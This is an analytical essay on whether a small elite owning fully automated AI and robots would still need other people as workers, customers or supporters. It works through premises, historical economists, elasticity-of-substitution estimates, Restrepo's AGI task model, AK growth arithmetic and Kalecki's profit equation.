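# What an elite that controls advanced AI would need from everyone else, and what follows for the rest of the economy

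## The argument that an AI-owning elite would need only energy and materials

Economists who write about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly ask what it will do to jobs and wages. A smaller literature, much of it by essayists, is about whether the people who own the machines would still need the rest of the population. One answer is that they would not, because a group that owned AI and robots able to do all work could make anything it wanted from energy and scarce materials, and would no longer need other people's labour or spending.

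The *owners* in this argument are the small group assumed to control advanced AI, the robots, and the capital that both run on. *Capital* means everything productive other than labour: machines, chips, buildings, software. *Everyone else* means the people who live mainly from wages, pensions or transfers and own little of that capital. *Full automation* is the supposed state in which machines can do every productive task at least as cheaply as people. It does not exist; anyone who puts the argument forward supposes it and reasons from there. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

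1. Machines can do all work.
2. Machines, energy and scarce materials can meet all the owners' wants.
3. The owners can keep their power without anyone else's help.
4. So everyone else's labour and spending are unnecessary to the owners.
5. So the owners will neglect or displace everyone else.

It is hard to reject (4) without rejecting (1), (2) or (3). If machines do all the work, the owners don't need anyone else's labour. If machines and materials meet the owners' wants, they have no reason to trade with outsiders. And if they can keep power without other people's help, they don't need to pay soldiers or keep voters content.

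Statement (5) does not follow from (4). A farmer does not need the sparrows in his barn, but they may do well anyway. Parents feed infants who contribute nothing. Reaching (5) requires another premise, about either motives or resources. The premise about motives is that the owners will provide for other people only as far as it benefits them. They would then neglect everyone else, but this would do harm only if those people could not make a living without the owners. The premise about resources is that the owners want for themselves the land, energy or minerals that everyone else lives on. They would then displace other people, even if they bore them no ill will.

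### What it is to need somebody

Whether the rich need the poor depends on what the rich want to achieve and what alternatives they have. The owners *need* a group of people for a goal, and the group is *indispensable* for that goal, if nothing the owners can do would achieve it without the group's contribution. The group is merely *useful* if the owners could achieve the goal without it but would pay something for what it adds.

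Let V₁ be the value to the owners of the best outcome they can achieve with the group's help, before paying for it, and V₀ the value of the best they can achieve without it. The group is useful whenever V₁ is greater than V₀, and the most the owners would pay for its help is V₁ − V₀. The group is indispensable if no plan without its help reaches the owners' goal. Both ideas apply primarily to groups rather than individuals. A haulage firm can easily manage without any one of its drivers but not without all of them, which is why strikes work.

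Suppose an employer cannot drive and relies on a chauffeur as the only way to get to the office. The chauffeur is indispensable for that trip until the employer buys a self-driving car. He may still be useful after that, because the employer may like his company, want someone to carry the bags, or distrust the car in snow. But if all that is worth only 40 dollars a day to the employer, on top of what the car provides, and the chauffeur cannot live on less than 60, he will lose his job even though he is still useful.

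If the employer instead wants to arrive with a man in a cap at the wheel, no machine can meet that goal, and a human chauffeur is indispensable again. The employer wants a *human-provided service*, one that the buyer values partly because a person performs it. Premise (2) is therefore false of this employer, but only narrowly. He needs a chauffeur, but any of thousands would do, so competition among them may hold the wage near the lowest that any of them will accept.

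So people whose work remains useful can still become much poorer. English handloom weavers could still earn a wage, but its real value more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024).

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes a similar distinction between having a job and having a materially vital one. A strike by truck drivers would halt the economy, while a strike by podcasters and personal chefs would have little effect. The essay grants, for argument's sake, that people displaced by AI might all find new work in care, teaching, hospitality and the arts, where customers want a human being. It concludes that they would still have lost their *economic leverage*, the influence people have because withholding their work would hurt production or public revenue. But rich countries have moved steadily into services without becoming less democratic, which is awkward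 for this view. The essay replies that about a fifth of the French economy lies outside services and can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the dockers' leverage. This reply is hard to falsify, as the essay's author concedes, because it predicts no effect until the last vital job has gone.

People can matter to the owners as workers, as customers, and as supporters who provide the obedience, votes, taxes and armed service that holding power ordinarily requires. A person may matter in one of these roles but not in another. Pensioners in a rich country, for example, do little paid work, but they spend and vote. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* ranks their political weight first among the reasons its own forecast might fail.

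In the numbered argument, premise (1) implies that the elite would not need other people as workers, and premise (3) implies that it would not need them as supporters. The most common objection to the argument is that the elite would still need customers to buy its products. The reply depends on premise (2), under which owners whose machines make what they want directly have no reason to sell to anyone.

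Premise (3) assumes more than it may appear to. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* offers a rough formula for political power, which its author does not present as a complete theory:

Power ⟺ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say when it can act together and can either fight or withhold its work. So even if machines take over the work, the owners are safe from everyone else only if machines also do the fighting or surveillance keeps people from acting together.

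### Sismondi, Ricardo and the redundant population

The idea is about two hundred years old. The Swiss economist and historian Sismondi, an early critic of the school of Adam Smith and David Ricardo, imagined a king left alone in England who turns a crank to make automata do all the country's work. Sismondi meant this as a reductio ad absurdum of measuring a nation by its wealth, since by that measure the king's England would lack nothing even though nobody else lived there. The king's situation fully satisfies premises (1) and (2), and (3) is not a concern for him because he has no subjects left.

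Sismondi also gave a more everyday version, with figures. A piece of land, well cultivated, yields produce worth 1,000 shillings, of which the proprietor receives 100 as rent. He reckons he would get 110 if he let it go to pasture, so he dismisses the vinedresser and gains 10 shillings, while the nation loses 890. The example depends on the difference between the gross product, which feeds everybody who works the land, and the net product, which is all that interests the owner. Sismondi could point to real cases in Scotland, where great landowners had turned their estates over to open pasture and driven the tenants into the towns or onto ships for America.

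The tenants in that story grew nearly all of what the land produced, but they lost their place because the owner had a slightly better use for it. The story involves no automatons, and it is an early and fairly pure example of the resource premise that step (5) requires.

Still, Sismondi did not oppose machinery itself. Even Lenin, whose polemic *A Characterisation of Economic Romanticism* treats him as a sentimental reactionary, accepted that he thought machines harmful only in an economy where higher productivity brings workers neither more to consume nor shorter hours. Sismondi blamed the distribution of ownership. The modern argument also depends on concentrated ownership, because full automation under wide ownership would leave no separate class of owners.

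Ricardo came to a similar worry after changing his mind about machinery. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) did not discuss any ill effects of machinery on workers, as Knowable Magazine notes in an article on AI and the industrial revolution, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. But in a chapter on machinery added in 1821, he allowed that whatever raises a country's net revenue "may at the same time render the population redundant". Net revenue here is roughly what remains for landlords and capitalists after the costs of production, including wages. The leading theorist of the day was conceding that the same change could raise owners' income and leave workers with nothing to do. However, he said only that this may happen, and he was writing about machines that replaced some workers and left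 plenty of tasks for others. Many of the home spinners displaced by the new machinery went into weaving, where yarn was now cheap.

The economist Paul Krugman observes that people have feared for two centuries that machines would destroy work, and that such predictions have been mostly wrong, though not always and not for all workers. Larry Liu of Morgan State University reads Marx as not expecting mass technological unemployment under capitalism. The record of mostly failed predictions is a good reason to doubt that premise (1) will come true soon. It isn't evidence about what would follow if the premise did come true, because every earlier machine left people work that it could not do, and full automation by definition leaves none.

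The writer Peter Frase called the bleakest version "exterminism" in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay in the magazine *Jacobin*, where he listed it as one of four directions that society might take. *Viewpoint* (Samothrakis, 2018), a short paper on AI and labour, sets out the reasoning usually given for such an outcome. Once machines can do people's work, part of humanity becomes superfluous. Unable to sell its labour, it loses the means to live and gradually dies off. In this account, these people die of neglect, and nobody has to kill them. The reasoning rests on the unstated assumption that they could get food only by earning wages.

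Samothrakis himself expects something close to the opposite, namely much longer working hours. He points to the first industrial revolution, when a working year of about 180 days, at 11 hours a day, gave way to nearly full-year work at 69 hours a week. Hours fell from about 1870, and on his reading they began to rise again around 1980, with the labour movement too weak to stop it. The trend is a thin basis for a forecast. It also stops short of the case at issue, because he exempts machines that could replace people entirely and cost less to reproduce. Once such machines exist, he says, there is a case for exterminism. (In 2018 he guessed that they were at least a century away.)

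In a section of the same paper headed "Money Power", Samothrakis asks what the upper strata of society do with the labour and natural resources they consume. They use some of it for idleness and rare delicacies, but he argues that they use the more important part to reshape society to suit their own desires, so that command over labour becomes command over people. He sees no sign of that changing.

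The claim takes up one paragraph and has almost no evidence behind it. If it is right, though, it undermines premise (2) however good robots become. An owner who wants to change how other people live needs those people, and energy and materials cannot replace them. Those people would not necessarily be well off, because an owner could rule or impress them without paying them anything.

### Who argues this way now

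The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives an unusually full statement of the argument that includes all five steps. He starts from the claim that the powerful have depended on other people's labor throughout history. Feudal lords could not grow their own food, and industrialists could not run factories without workers or, later, without engineers and managers. The powerful therefore had an interest in keeping other people alive and, in time, healthy and educated. He argues that AI and humanoid robots would end that dependence.

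To show how the owners could live, Carvalho imagines a rich family with a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. With sufficiently advanced machines, it could convert the factory to make robots that work in the house and grow food and cotton on the family's land. It would no longer need customers, and the government would have no transactions to tax. People outside the household would matter only as consumers, and only while they had wealth left to spend.

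On premise (3), he argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared revolt and the disruption of industry. He adds that AI would weaken both threats, partly by suppressing dissent and keeping people passive with virtual worlds.

Carvalho also recognizes that (5) needs more support, and he supplies both missing premises. On motives, he expects the rich to lose their moral commitment to other people as they stop dealing with them, whereas a feudal lord lived among his steward, clerk and blacksmith and owed them customary duties. On resources, he suggests that the elite might see no reason for the masses to exist once machines provide the same services using less energy. He calls the scenario a tail risk. Its steps are plausible, but he gives no estimate for any of them.

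The household example is the weakest part of the argument. A family with one factory and some land does not have a chip plant, a copper mine or a pharmaceutical laboratory, and a household that made everything for itself would lose most of the gains from specialisation. Carvalho partly concedes this, writing that families could integrate "at least partially" and adding in a footnote that the elite might form a club whose members trade critical resources only among themselves. Such a club is more believable than a self-sufficient household, but each owner would still need other owners.

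In *When AIs become consumers*, the American writer Douglas Rushkoff (2025) describes a future in which AI agents are the customers. Technology companies would sell them energy, memory, network access and processing power, and the agents would pay with what they earned by working for other companies. A small elite would live in luxury with a few human servants. Rushkoff attributes this vision to the technology industry's billionaires but quotes none of them in support, so it is evidence only of what a critic believes they think. Although the scenario is meant to show that people have become superfluous, the rich still keep some of them as servants.

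Rushkoff accepts (4) but rejects (5). He compares people the owners no longer need with slaves freed because their masters have no more use for them. He reasons that if investors lose interest in food and housing, everyone else can run them in common for their own benefit. He expects conflict to persist only over energy. Carvalho and Rushkoff agree that the owners could do without everyone else, but they disagree about whether the owners would leave enough for the others.

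The answer depends partly on what the owners still want, and these writers list much more than "energy and luxury materials". Carvalho's family starts with land and wants buildings, food, clothing, education and entertainment. The online essay The Intelligence Curse, which likens income from AI to income from oil, predicts that land, energy, computing power, manufacturing hubs, data centres and robots will keep their value.

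Full automation does shorten these lists. Machines that can do all work can make more robots, data centres, computing power, food and clothing from energy and minerals. The most important minerals may then be the ordinary ones used in chips and wiring. But machines cannot manufacture a coastline or a riverside site, and solar panels, mines and farms all take up space, so the list of energy and materials needs at least one more item, land. Everyone else already occupies land, so adding it goes some way towards supplying the resource premise that step (5) was missing.

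## Whether production could run without human workers

Land, energy and minerals are of no use to their owners until something turns them into goods. Premise (1) is that machines could do this alone. Every machine so far has needed people to run it, mend it or build the next one, so anyone who bought more machines soon wanted more workers. Economists have tried to measure how far machines can replace workers, using a single number called the elasticity of substitution.

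### Complements and substitutes

Suppose an economy makes one good from capital K and labour L, according to the formula

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and r determines how easily machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). For example, the elasticity is 2 if firms use 2% more machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are *gross complements*, and accumulating capital raises the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to wages. When it is above 1, they are *gross substitutes*, and accumulating capital lowers the labour share.

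Let a be 0.5, keep L at 1, and let K grow from 1 to 9. Suppose competition leads each worker and each machine to earn what it adds to output at the margin. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula reduces to 2K/(K + 1), so output with nine machines is 1.8. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output with nine machines is (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1)², or 4.

| | K = 1 | K = 9, elasticity 0.5 | K = 9, elasticity 2 |
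|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Labour share | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Total wages | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Income from capital | 0.5 | 0.18 | 3 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners of capital have nine times as many machines but earn little more than a third of their old income, because there are too few workers for the machines. Adding more machines would raise output towards 2 but never past it. With an elasticity of 2, income from capital rises sixfold. Wages also double, even though the labour share halves, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean that workers are getting poorer.

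The labour share also does not settle whether the owners need workers. That depends on how much can be produced when L is zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, output falls to zero however many machines there are, so labour is indispensable. At an elasticity of 2, nine machines with no workers still produce 2.25. In the terms of the earlier definition, V₁ is 4 and V₀ is 2.25, so the owners would pay at most 1.75 for everyone's labour together, and at competitive wages they pay 1. In this case workers are useful to the owners but not indispensable.

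### The record so far

Capital and labour seem to have been complements so far. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias (the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others) and for two choices of method that raise the estimates.

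All of these figures are below 1, which implies that production would stop without workers. But they differ considerably in how soon a shortage of workers would limit output. In the worked example, the most that one unit of labour could produce with unlimited machines is about 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 100 at an elasticity of 0.87. At the top of the range that Knoblach and colleagues give, owners could become far richer before a shortage of workers constrained them.

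In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel add some circumstantial evidence. They observe that capital's share of income in the developed world has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent, which would be a strange coincidence if accumulation steadily pushed it up. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. And if capital could already multiply without much help from workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

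The French economist Thomas Piketty disagreed that capital and labour were complements in the past. He pointed out that Britain and France had less capital in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income also fell in those years. If capital and labour were complements, scarcer capital should have taken a larger share. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may reverse once one leaves out housing and adjusts for depreciation and prices. Their argument is stronger, since Piketty's rests on one episode in two countries.

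They nevertheless expect full automation to turn capital from a complement to labour into a substitute for it. They argue that returns to capital have fallen as it accumulated because extra capital is of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer does little for somebody with two hands. Robots that can do whatever people can do would not need workers to operate them, so they would stay useful as they multiplied. Wages would no longer correct the imbalance between capital and labour, and robot owners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

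This conclusion rests on the supposition more than on any data, since the estimates above all concern machines that needed operators. The case for expecting machines that need no operators is weaker. Trammell and Patel find it hard to deny that all work will be automated, given how valuable that would be, but an invention's value gives people a reason to attempt it without guaranteeing that they will succeed.

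### Restrepo's economy of tasks

A formula with only K and L in it cannot show how one kind of economy would become the other. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from individual tasks instead. (He discloses that he has sat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.) For each task, the amount of work done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is *compute*, meaning computing capacity, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo makes two assumptions. The first is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as a state where α is finite for every task, so that enough compute could do anything people do. The other is that compute grows without limit. AGI in this sense is weaker than full automation, because a machine may be able to do a job and still cost more than a person.

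He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand, or else become infinitely valuable, if output is to keep growing. His possible examples include producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and keeping order. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed while everything else grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics.

Machines eventually take on every bottleneck. Suppose only people repaired power lines, and this work was a bottleneck. As compute expanded, the economy would produce more of everything else while the amount of line repair stayed the same. Each hour of repair would become more valuable, until it was profitable to use compute for it too. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because enough of them already do it cheaply.

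In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

Y = A(Q + H)

where H is all human work expressed as the compute it would take to replace it, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. The plus sign matters most here. Before AGI, machines and people multiplied each other's contributions, and taking away the people could bring everything down. Afterwards, taking them away costs the owners A × H and leaves A × Q untouched. Restrepo's own summary is that "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

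People would still earn wages. If the compute needed to do an hour of bookkeeping could otherwise produce 30 dollars' worth of goods, a bookkeeper could earn 30 dollars an hour, because hiring her would free that compute. She could not earn more, so wages would stop rising with output, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero as compute grew.

How fast the labour share falls depends on how much compute there is. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, and matching eight billion would take at least 80,000 times as much compute. His estimate of the world's capacity is out of date, since it uses a count from early 2023, and machines may do many jobs with far less computing than a brain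 performs. Still, on these figures, inventing AGI would not by itself make people dispensable in his model, because the owners would also have to build the computers. He cites an eventual limit of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and at that scale the labour share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always keep producing in the old way. His proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no useful compute, and it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He accepts that the argument fails if the old way of producing has to compete with the machines for another finite resource. Land, which was already on the owners' list, is one such resource.

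Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also emphasise resource limits in *Discussion*, a reply written for the same conference. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth whatever AI can do, so AI would have to find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for labour. They also think the definition of AGI is stricter than it needs to be. A machine cannot replace an athlete, because spectators pay to see human struggle, but output could still grow without limit if machines did some sufficient subset of tasks. This makes premise (1) easier to satisfy, because the owners would not need machines that can do everything.

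### When all income would go to capital

Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find that an economy that automates all tasks in the limit does not necessarily reach *capital dominance*, the state in which the owners of capital receive all of national income. Whether it does depends on a condition they derive, based on the ordinary forces that set wages and returns to capital.

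In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) gives such a condition for a standard growth model. People build machines only while the return on the next one covers its loss of value and the reward savers want for waiting. For capital to dwarf labour completely, the return must stay above this minimum however much capital accumulates. He thinks fast progress raises the minimum, since each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers want 3%, the minimum return is 33%.

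The worked example shows how much the depreciation rate matters. Suppose output is annual and a machine costs one unit of output. At an elasticity of 2, the ninth machine earns about 33% a year, and the return never falls below 25%, however many machines there are. With Albrecht's hurdle of 33%, accumulation would stop just short of ten machines, and labour would receive about a quarter of income. If machines depreciated by only 5% a year, the hurdle would be 8%, accumulation would never stop, and the labour share would fall towards zero.

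Obsolescence may matter less than Albrecht suggests. A chip that loses its resale value because a better one has appeared can still do the same calculations, and the better one does more of them for the same money. Computing capacity may therefore keep growing even if the loss of resale value discourages savers. Owners who produce for themselves can also ignore resale value.

The other route to a zero labour share is for workers and machines to be perfectly interchangeable. Albrecht also overstates this case when he writes that labour would become worthless however much capital there was. If a robot does a job 1% more cheaply than a worker, a pay cut of just over 1% makes the worker competitive again. The wage would fall to zero only if the robot's cost did, though it might well fall below what a person can live on.

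Scarce land could also slow accumulation, but it would not keep wages from falling. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income today goes to the owners of land and other natural resources, and they expect that share to rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to the owners, because they can do without workers long before labour's share of income reaches zero.

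### Closing the production loop

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but something has to build the chips. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's sequel to the essay with Patel, treats the making of machines separately from the making of things people consume. People may always want some human-provided services, such as concerts, but few buyers care whether a human being was involved in smelting the copper. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of machines changes each period by

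sAK − δK

where K is the number of machines, s the fraction of them set to building more machines, A the number each can build in a period, and δ the fraction that wears out. There is no L in it. (A model in which all output is proportional to capital in this way is called an AK economy.) If each robot can build half a robot a year, a fifth wear out, and all of them work at building robots, the stock grows by 30% a year and doubles in under three years. If each could build only a tenth of a robot a year, the stock would dwindle, even though the robots had every skill they needed.

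An equation can leave out labour, L, but actual production without workers requires a closed loop, in which machines can make, power and repair every machine among them, starting from ore and sunlight. Robots that assemble robots are a small part of that loop. The robots' motors require copper and magnets, which in turn require mines and refineries. Making their chips takes very pure silicon, purified gases and extremely precise optical equipment, each produced in specialised plants with specialised machines of their own. The loop also includes the power stations, transformers and cables that supply all of this with electricity, and the lorries and ships that connect the sites. All of these break, often in ways nobody planned for, so the loop also needs repair robots and a way to repair them.

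No single site could hold all this. Trammell and Patel note that the supply chains might be too long for any factory to copy itself on the spot, but that it would be enough for the network as a whole to reproduce itself. Carvalho's club of owners could therefore run a closed production loop, even though his self-sufficient household could not. Whether the owners still need workers also depends on what the robots can do. Albrecht distinguishes robots that maintain themselves and robots that dig up their own materials from robots that are only cheaper to build or easier to move. Cheap, mobile robots would speed up accumulation, but the owners would still need human workers such as electricians.

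Repair is probably the hardest part to automate. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that many things that are easy for people, such as moving about and handling objects, are hard for machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks cost more to automate than cognitive ones. If people keep some essential physical tasks, the labour share stays above zero even with unlimited compute. The paper doesn't estimate the actual difference in cost, so it shows only that physical work could protect wages.

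Any work that machines could not do would still require people, but it might not require many. Suppose, for illustration, that five million people working with today's machines could supply a small elite with everything it wanted. If machines took over 99.9% of that work, 5,000 people would be left, about one in every 1.6 million alive. Those 5,000 could stop production by walking out, but the owners would not need the other eight billion people for production. The remaining work would employ five million people again only if the owners came to want a thousand times as much.

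The labour share would be a bad guide in such a world. If L in the worked example stands for the hours of the 5,000 specialists, they would take 90% of income at an elasticity of 0.5. A statistician would then report the highest labour share on record while nearly everyone else had no job. The specialists' high pay might be temporary. Restrepo expects workers whose tasks are hard to automate to earn large premiums that vanish once an algorithm can do the last of those tasks. The owners would have strong reasons to pay for that algorithm, train more specialists, or make the existing ones partners.

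A better argument for needing a large population is that it supplies specialists. If only one person in ten thousand could learn the work, finding 5,000 of them would take a population of 50 million and schools good enough to identify them. The elite would have to keep that population healthy and educated, but it would be less than 1% of the people now alive.

The kind of work left for people matters more than whether any is left. If people are needed only to tune a few hundred lithography machines, almost nobody benefits. If they are needed for plumbing, wiring, lifting and mending, the owners would need a large workforce across the whole production loop, because this work is needed wherever there are machines. People with ordinary training could do it. Moravec's paradox gives some reason to expect such manual work to last longer than office work, but only while robots remain clumsy.

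### How far automation has gone

The national accounts show that the US economy still depends on labour. Fortune (2026) reported in September that labour's share of US output had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profit margins stood at a record 14.9% of GDP. Output grew by 1.7% in the second quarter and hours worked rose by 0.3%, whereas one would expect hours to fall if machines were displacing labour across the whole economy.

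The falling labour share is weak evidence that capital and labour have become substitutes. It fits what the worked example predicts for substitutes, but a few very profitable firms can also push the share down without any change in how easily machines replace workers. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap mostly predate the AI boom. He thinks the share could fall below 50% if the gains keep going to capital and to a limited number of firms.

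Even when a task can be automated, automating it may not be worthwhile. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), cited by Thompson and colleagues, estimated that for tasks computer vision could already do, it would still pay to employ people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Ten years of halving would cut that cost about a thousandfold, so the estimate must depend on tasks for which automation starts out far more expensive than using a person who is already there. The estimate also covers only vision, and a cheap general-purpose system that needed no tailoring to each workplace would weaken it.

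Computing power may become harder to expand. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Those figures are old and exclude the parallel chips that run most AI, which kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, and more efficient hardware as much as a 45-fold increase. Spending on more chips contributed the most, and it is the one of the three that depends directly on mines, factories and power stations.

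Predictions of when all work will be automated differ widely. Trammell and Patel write that full automation is likely to come soon if forecasters and AI developers are right, but Forethought cites a survey published in 2025 in which the median AI researcher expected it soon after 2100. Both predictions concern the automation of all work, which is more than the owners need. A country could automate most of its office work and still depend on people to run its mines and substations. It could also automate all the work the owners depend on while most of its inhabitants still had jobs.

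## Whether an economy can grow without ordinary consumers

If mines, factories and power stations could run without workers, their owners would still need buyers for the output. The workers they dismissed would have been among those buyers, but without wages they would have little to spend.

People usually make this objection with an anecdote about Henry Ford II and the union leader Walter Reuther. Ford is showing Reuther around a newly automated car plant in the 1960s and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. The story is at best half true. *Quote in the News* (Lighter, 2014), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces findings from the website Quote Investigator. Reuther did claim to have had such an exchange, but in the early 1950s and with an unnamed company official. The earliest evidence of it comes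 from a union conference on automation in November 1954.

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, asks Reuther's question about AI in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026). He writes that AI companies are worth little without demand for their products, and that people who have lost their pay cannot buy them. He suggests taxing wealth or profits, or having a public fund own half of all AI shares, and he thinks the companies should want this in their own interest. He is right about a company that sells subscriptions to office workers, but an economy has other buyers, who could in principle replace the ones who drop out.

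### Who does the spending

Economists add up a country's spending on new goods and services as

Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

where Y is gross domestic product (GDP), C is consumption by households, I is investment in such things as machines, buildings and software, G is what the government buys, X is exports and M is imports. For the world as a whole, exports equal imports and the last term is zero. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot tell anyone whether the spending will happen. It also puts no condition on who the buyers are. A yacht counts for as much as ten thousand pairs of shoes if it costs as much, and so does a robot that one mine owner buys from another.

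Spending on output is somebody's income. When a firm replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year with a machine, the firm's owners keep that money, pay some of it to the machine's maker, or pass some on to customers through lower prices. Automation therefore leaves the economy as a whole with enough income to buy what it produces, but it moves income from people who spend nearly all of it to people who may spend less of it.

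*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve paper's estimate that the top fifth of US households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while the rest spend about 7.5 cents. At those rates, moving 100 dollars of wealth from the rest to the top fifth would cut consumption by 6.70 dollars. Total spending need not fall if the rich buy something else with the money, such as machines. If they don't, Reich's worry is justified, and a sudden loss of wages could cause a slump even if the owners' spending caught up later.

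### An economy that pays no wages

An AK economy, in which capital is the only input, shows what would happen if the owners did buy machines. Suppose they start with 100 units of capital, each of which produces 0.3 units of output a year. They invest 80% of the output and consume the rest, and 10% of the capital wears out each year. In the first year, they produce 30 units, invest 24 and consume 6. Ten units of capital wear out, so the second year begins with 114.

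| Year | Capital at the start | Output | Investment | Owners' consumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 114 | 34.2 | 27.4 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 168.9 | 50.7 | 40.5 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 325.2 | 97.6 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 0 |

Capital, output and the owners' consumption all grow by 14% a year, although nobody else buys anything. The mine owners buy diggers, the digger makers buy machine tools, and the power companies buy solar panels. The owners consume a fifth of output, including food, houses and holidays that they buy from one another.

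Ordinary consumers would slow this economy's growth. Suppose a government taxed away 6 of the first year's 30 units and gave them to everyone else, who spent them on food. If the owners still consumed 6 units themselves, investment would fall to 18 and growth to 8%. There might still be excellent reasons for such a tax other than growth.

The result depends on several assumptions besides full automation. One is that the owners invest whatever they do not consume. If they consumed 6 units and invested only 15, they would sell 21 of the 30 units they could produce, leaving nearly a third of their capacity idle, and growth would fall to 5%. A second assumption is that materials do not run out, so the hundredth mine is as productive as the first. The owners must also trade with one another, since no single owner makes everything in the loop.

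The boldest assumption is that the return on capital stays constant. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an essay from July 2025, notes that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods of rapid growth led by investment and government spending, and that these periods ended. It also notes that investment stops when it no longer earns a return. Returns would fall in any economy where capital and labour are complements, as they seem to have been so far. In the AK economy, the hundredth unit of capital earns as much as the first. So those periods are weak evidence that growth in an AK economy would need consumers, though they remain a good guide to any economy where machines still need people.

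The essay's own explanation is that consumers mattered because they turned what they consumed into higher productivity. The car, for example, raised output in other industries by making people more mobile. The essay expects AI to take over this role if it becomes able to innovate. The car is an awkward example, because lorries raised other industries' productivity directly by moving goods. The explanation is also really about labour, because people who contribute to growth in this way do so as workers and inventors, and their consumption matters because it makes them better at those jobs.

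### Tugan-Baranovsky, his critics and Kalecki

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, reached much the same conclusion more than a century ago, using Karl Marx's method. Marx had divided industry into a branch that makes means of production, such as machines and raw materials, and a branch that makes consumer goods, and had worked out how much each had to buy from the other for both to grow. Tugan-Baranovsky argued that demand would be sufficient, however little workers consumed, as long as investment went to the various branches in the right proportions. Even if machines replaced every worker but one, he argued, capital would go on growing. Sismondi had presented a similar case, the king turning his crank, as an absurdity, but Tugan-Baranovsky did not.

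Other Marxists, among them Karl Kautsky and Rosa Luxemburg, objected that production must in the end serve consumption. An industry that digs coal to make steel, in order to make machines that dig more coal, seems to serve nobody. The objection combines two claims. The first is about demand, that the machine makers must run out of buyers, and the worked example is a counterexample to it. The second is about purpose, that nobody would keep paying for such a circle without expecting to get something out of it. This is much harder to deny, but the owners could be the ones who benefit, and the objection is no reason for them to share their consumption with anyone.

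The Polish economist Michał Kalecki explained where profits come from in such an economy. Take a closed economy with no government, in which workers spend all their wages. Total income is wages W plus profits P, and total spending is workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption C꜀ and investment I. Workers' consumption equals W, so it cancels out, leaving

P = C꜀ + I

Businesses as a group get back from workers only the wages they paid them, so their profits equal what capitalists spend on consumption and investment. Kalecki held that this spending determines profits, because capitalists can decide to spend more but cannot decide to earn more. In the worked example, wages are zero and profits before depreciation are 24 + 6, or 30.

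This is the best answer to Reuther's question for the economy as a whole. A car maker can profit from selling to another company's workers, but employers as a group cannot profit from getting back the wages they paid. Losing workers as customers removes a source of profit only if the workers had been spending more than their wages, for example by borrowing. However, the same equation implies that if all the owners cut investment because they expected poor sales, they would reduce one another's sales.

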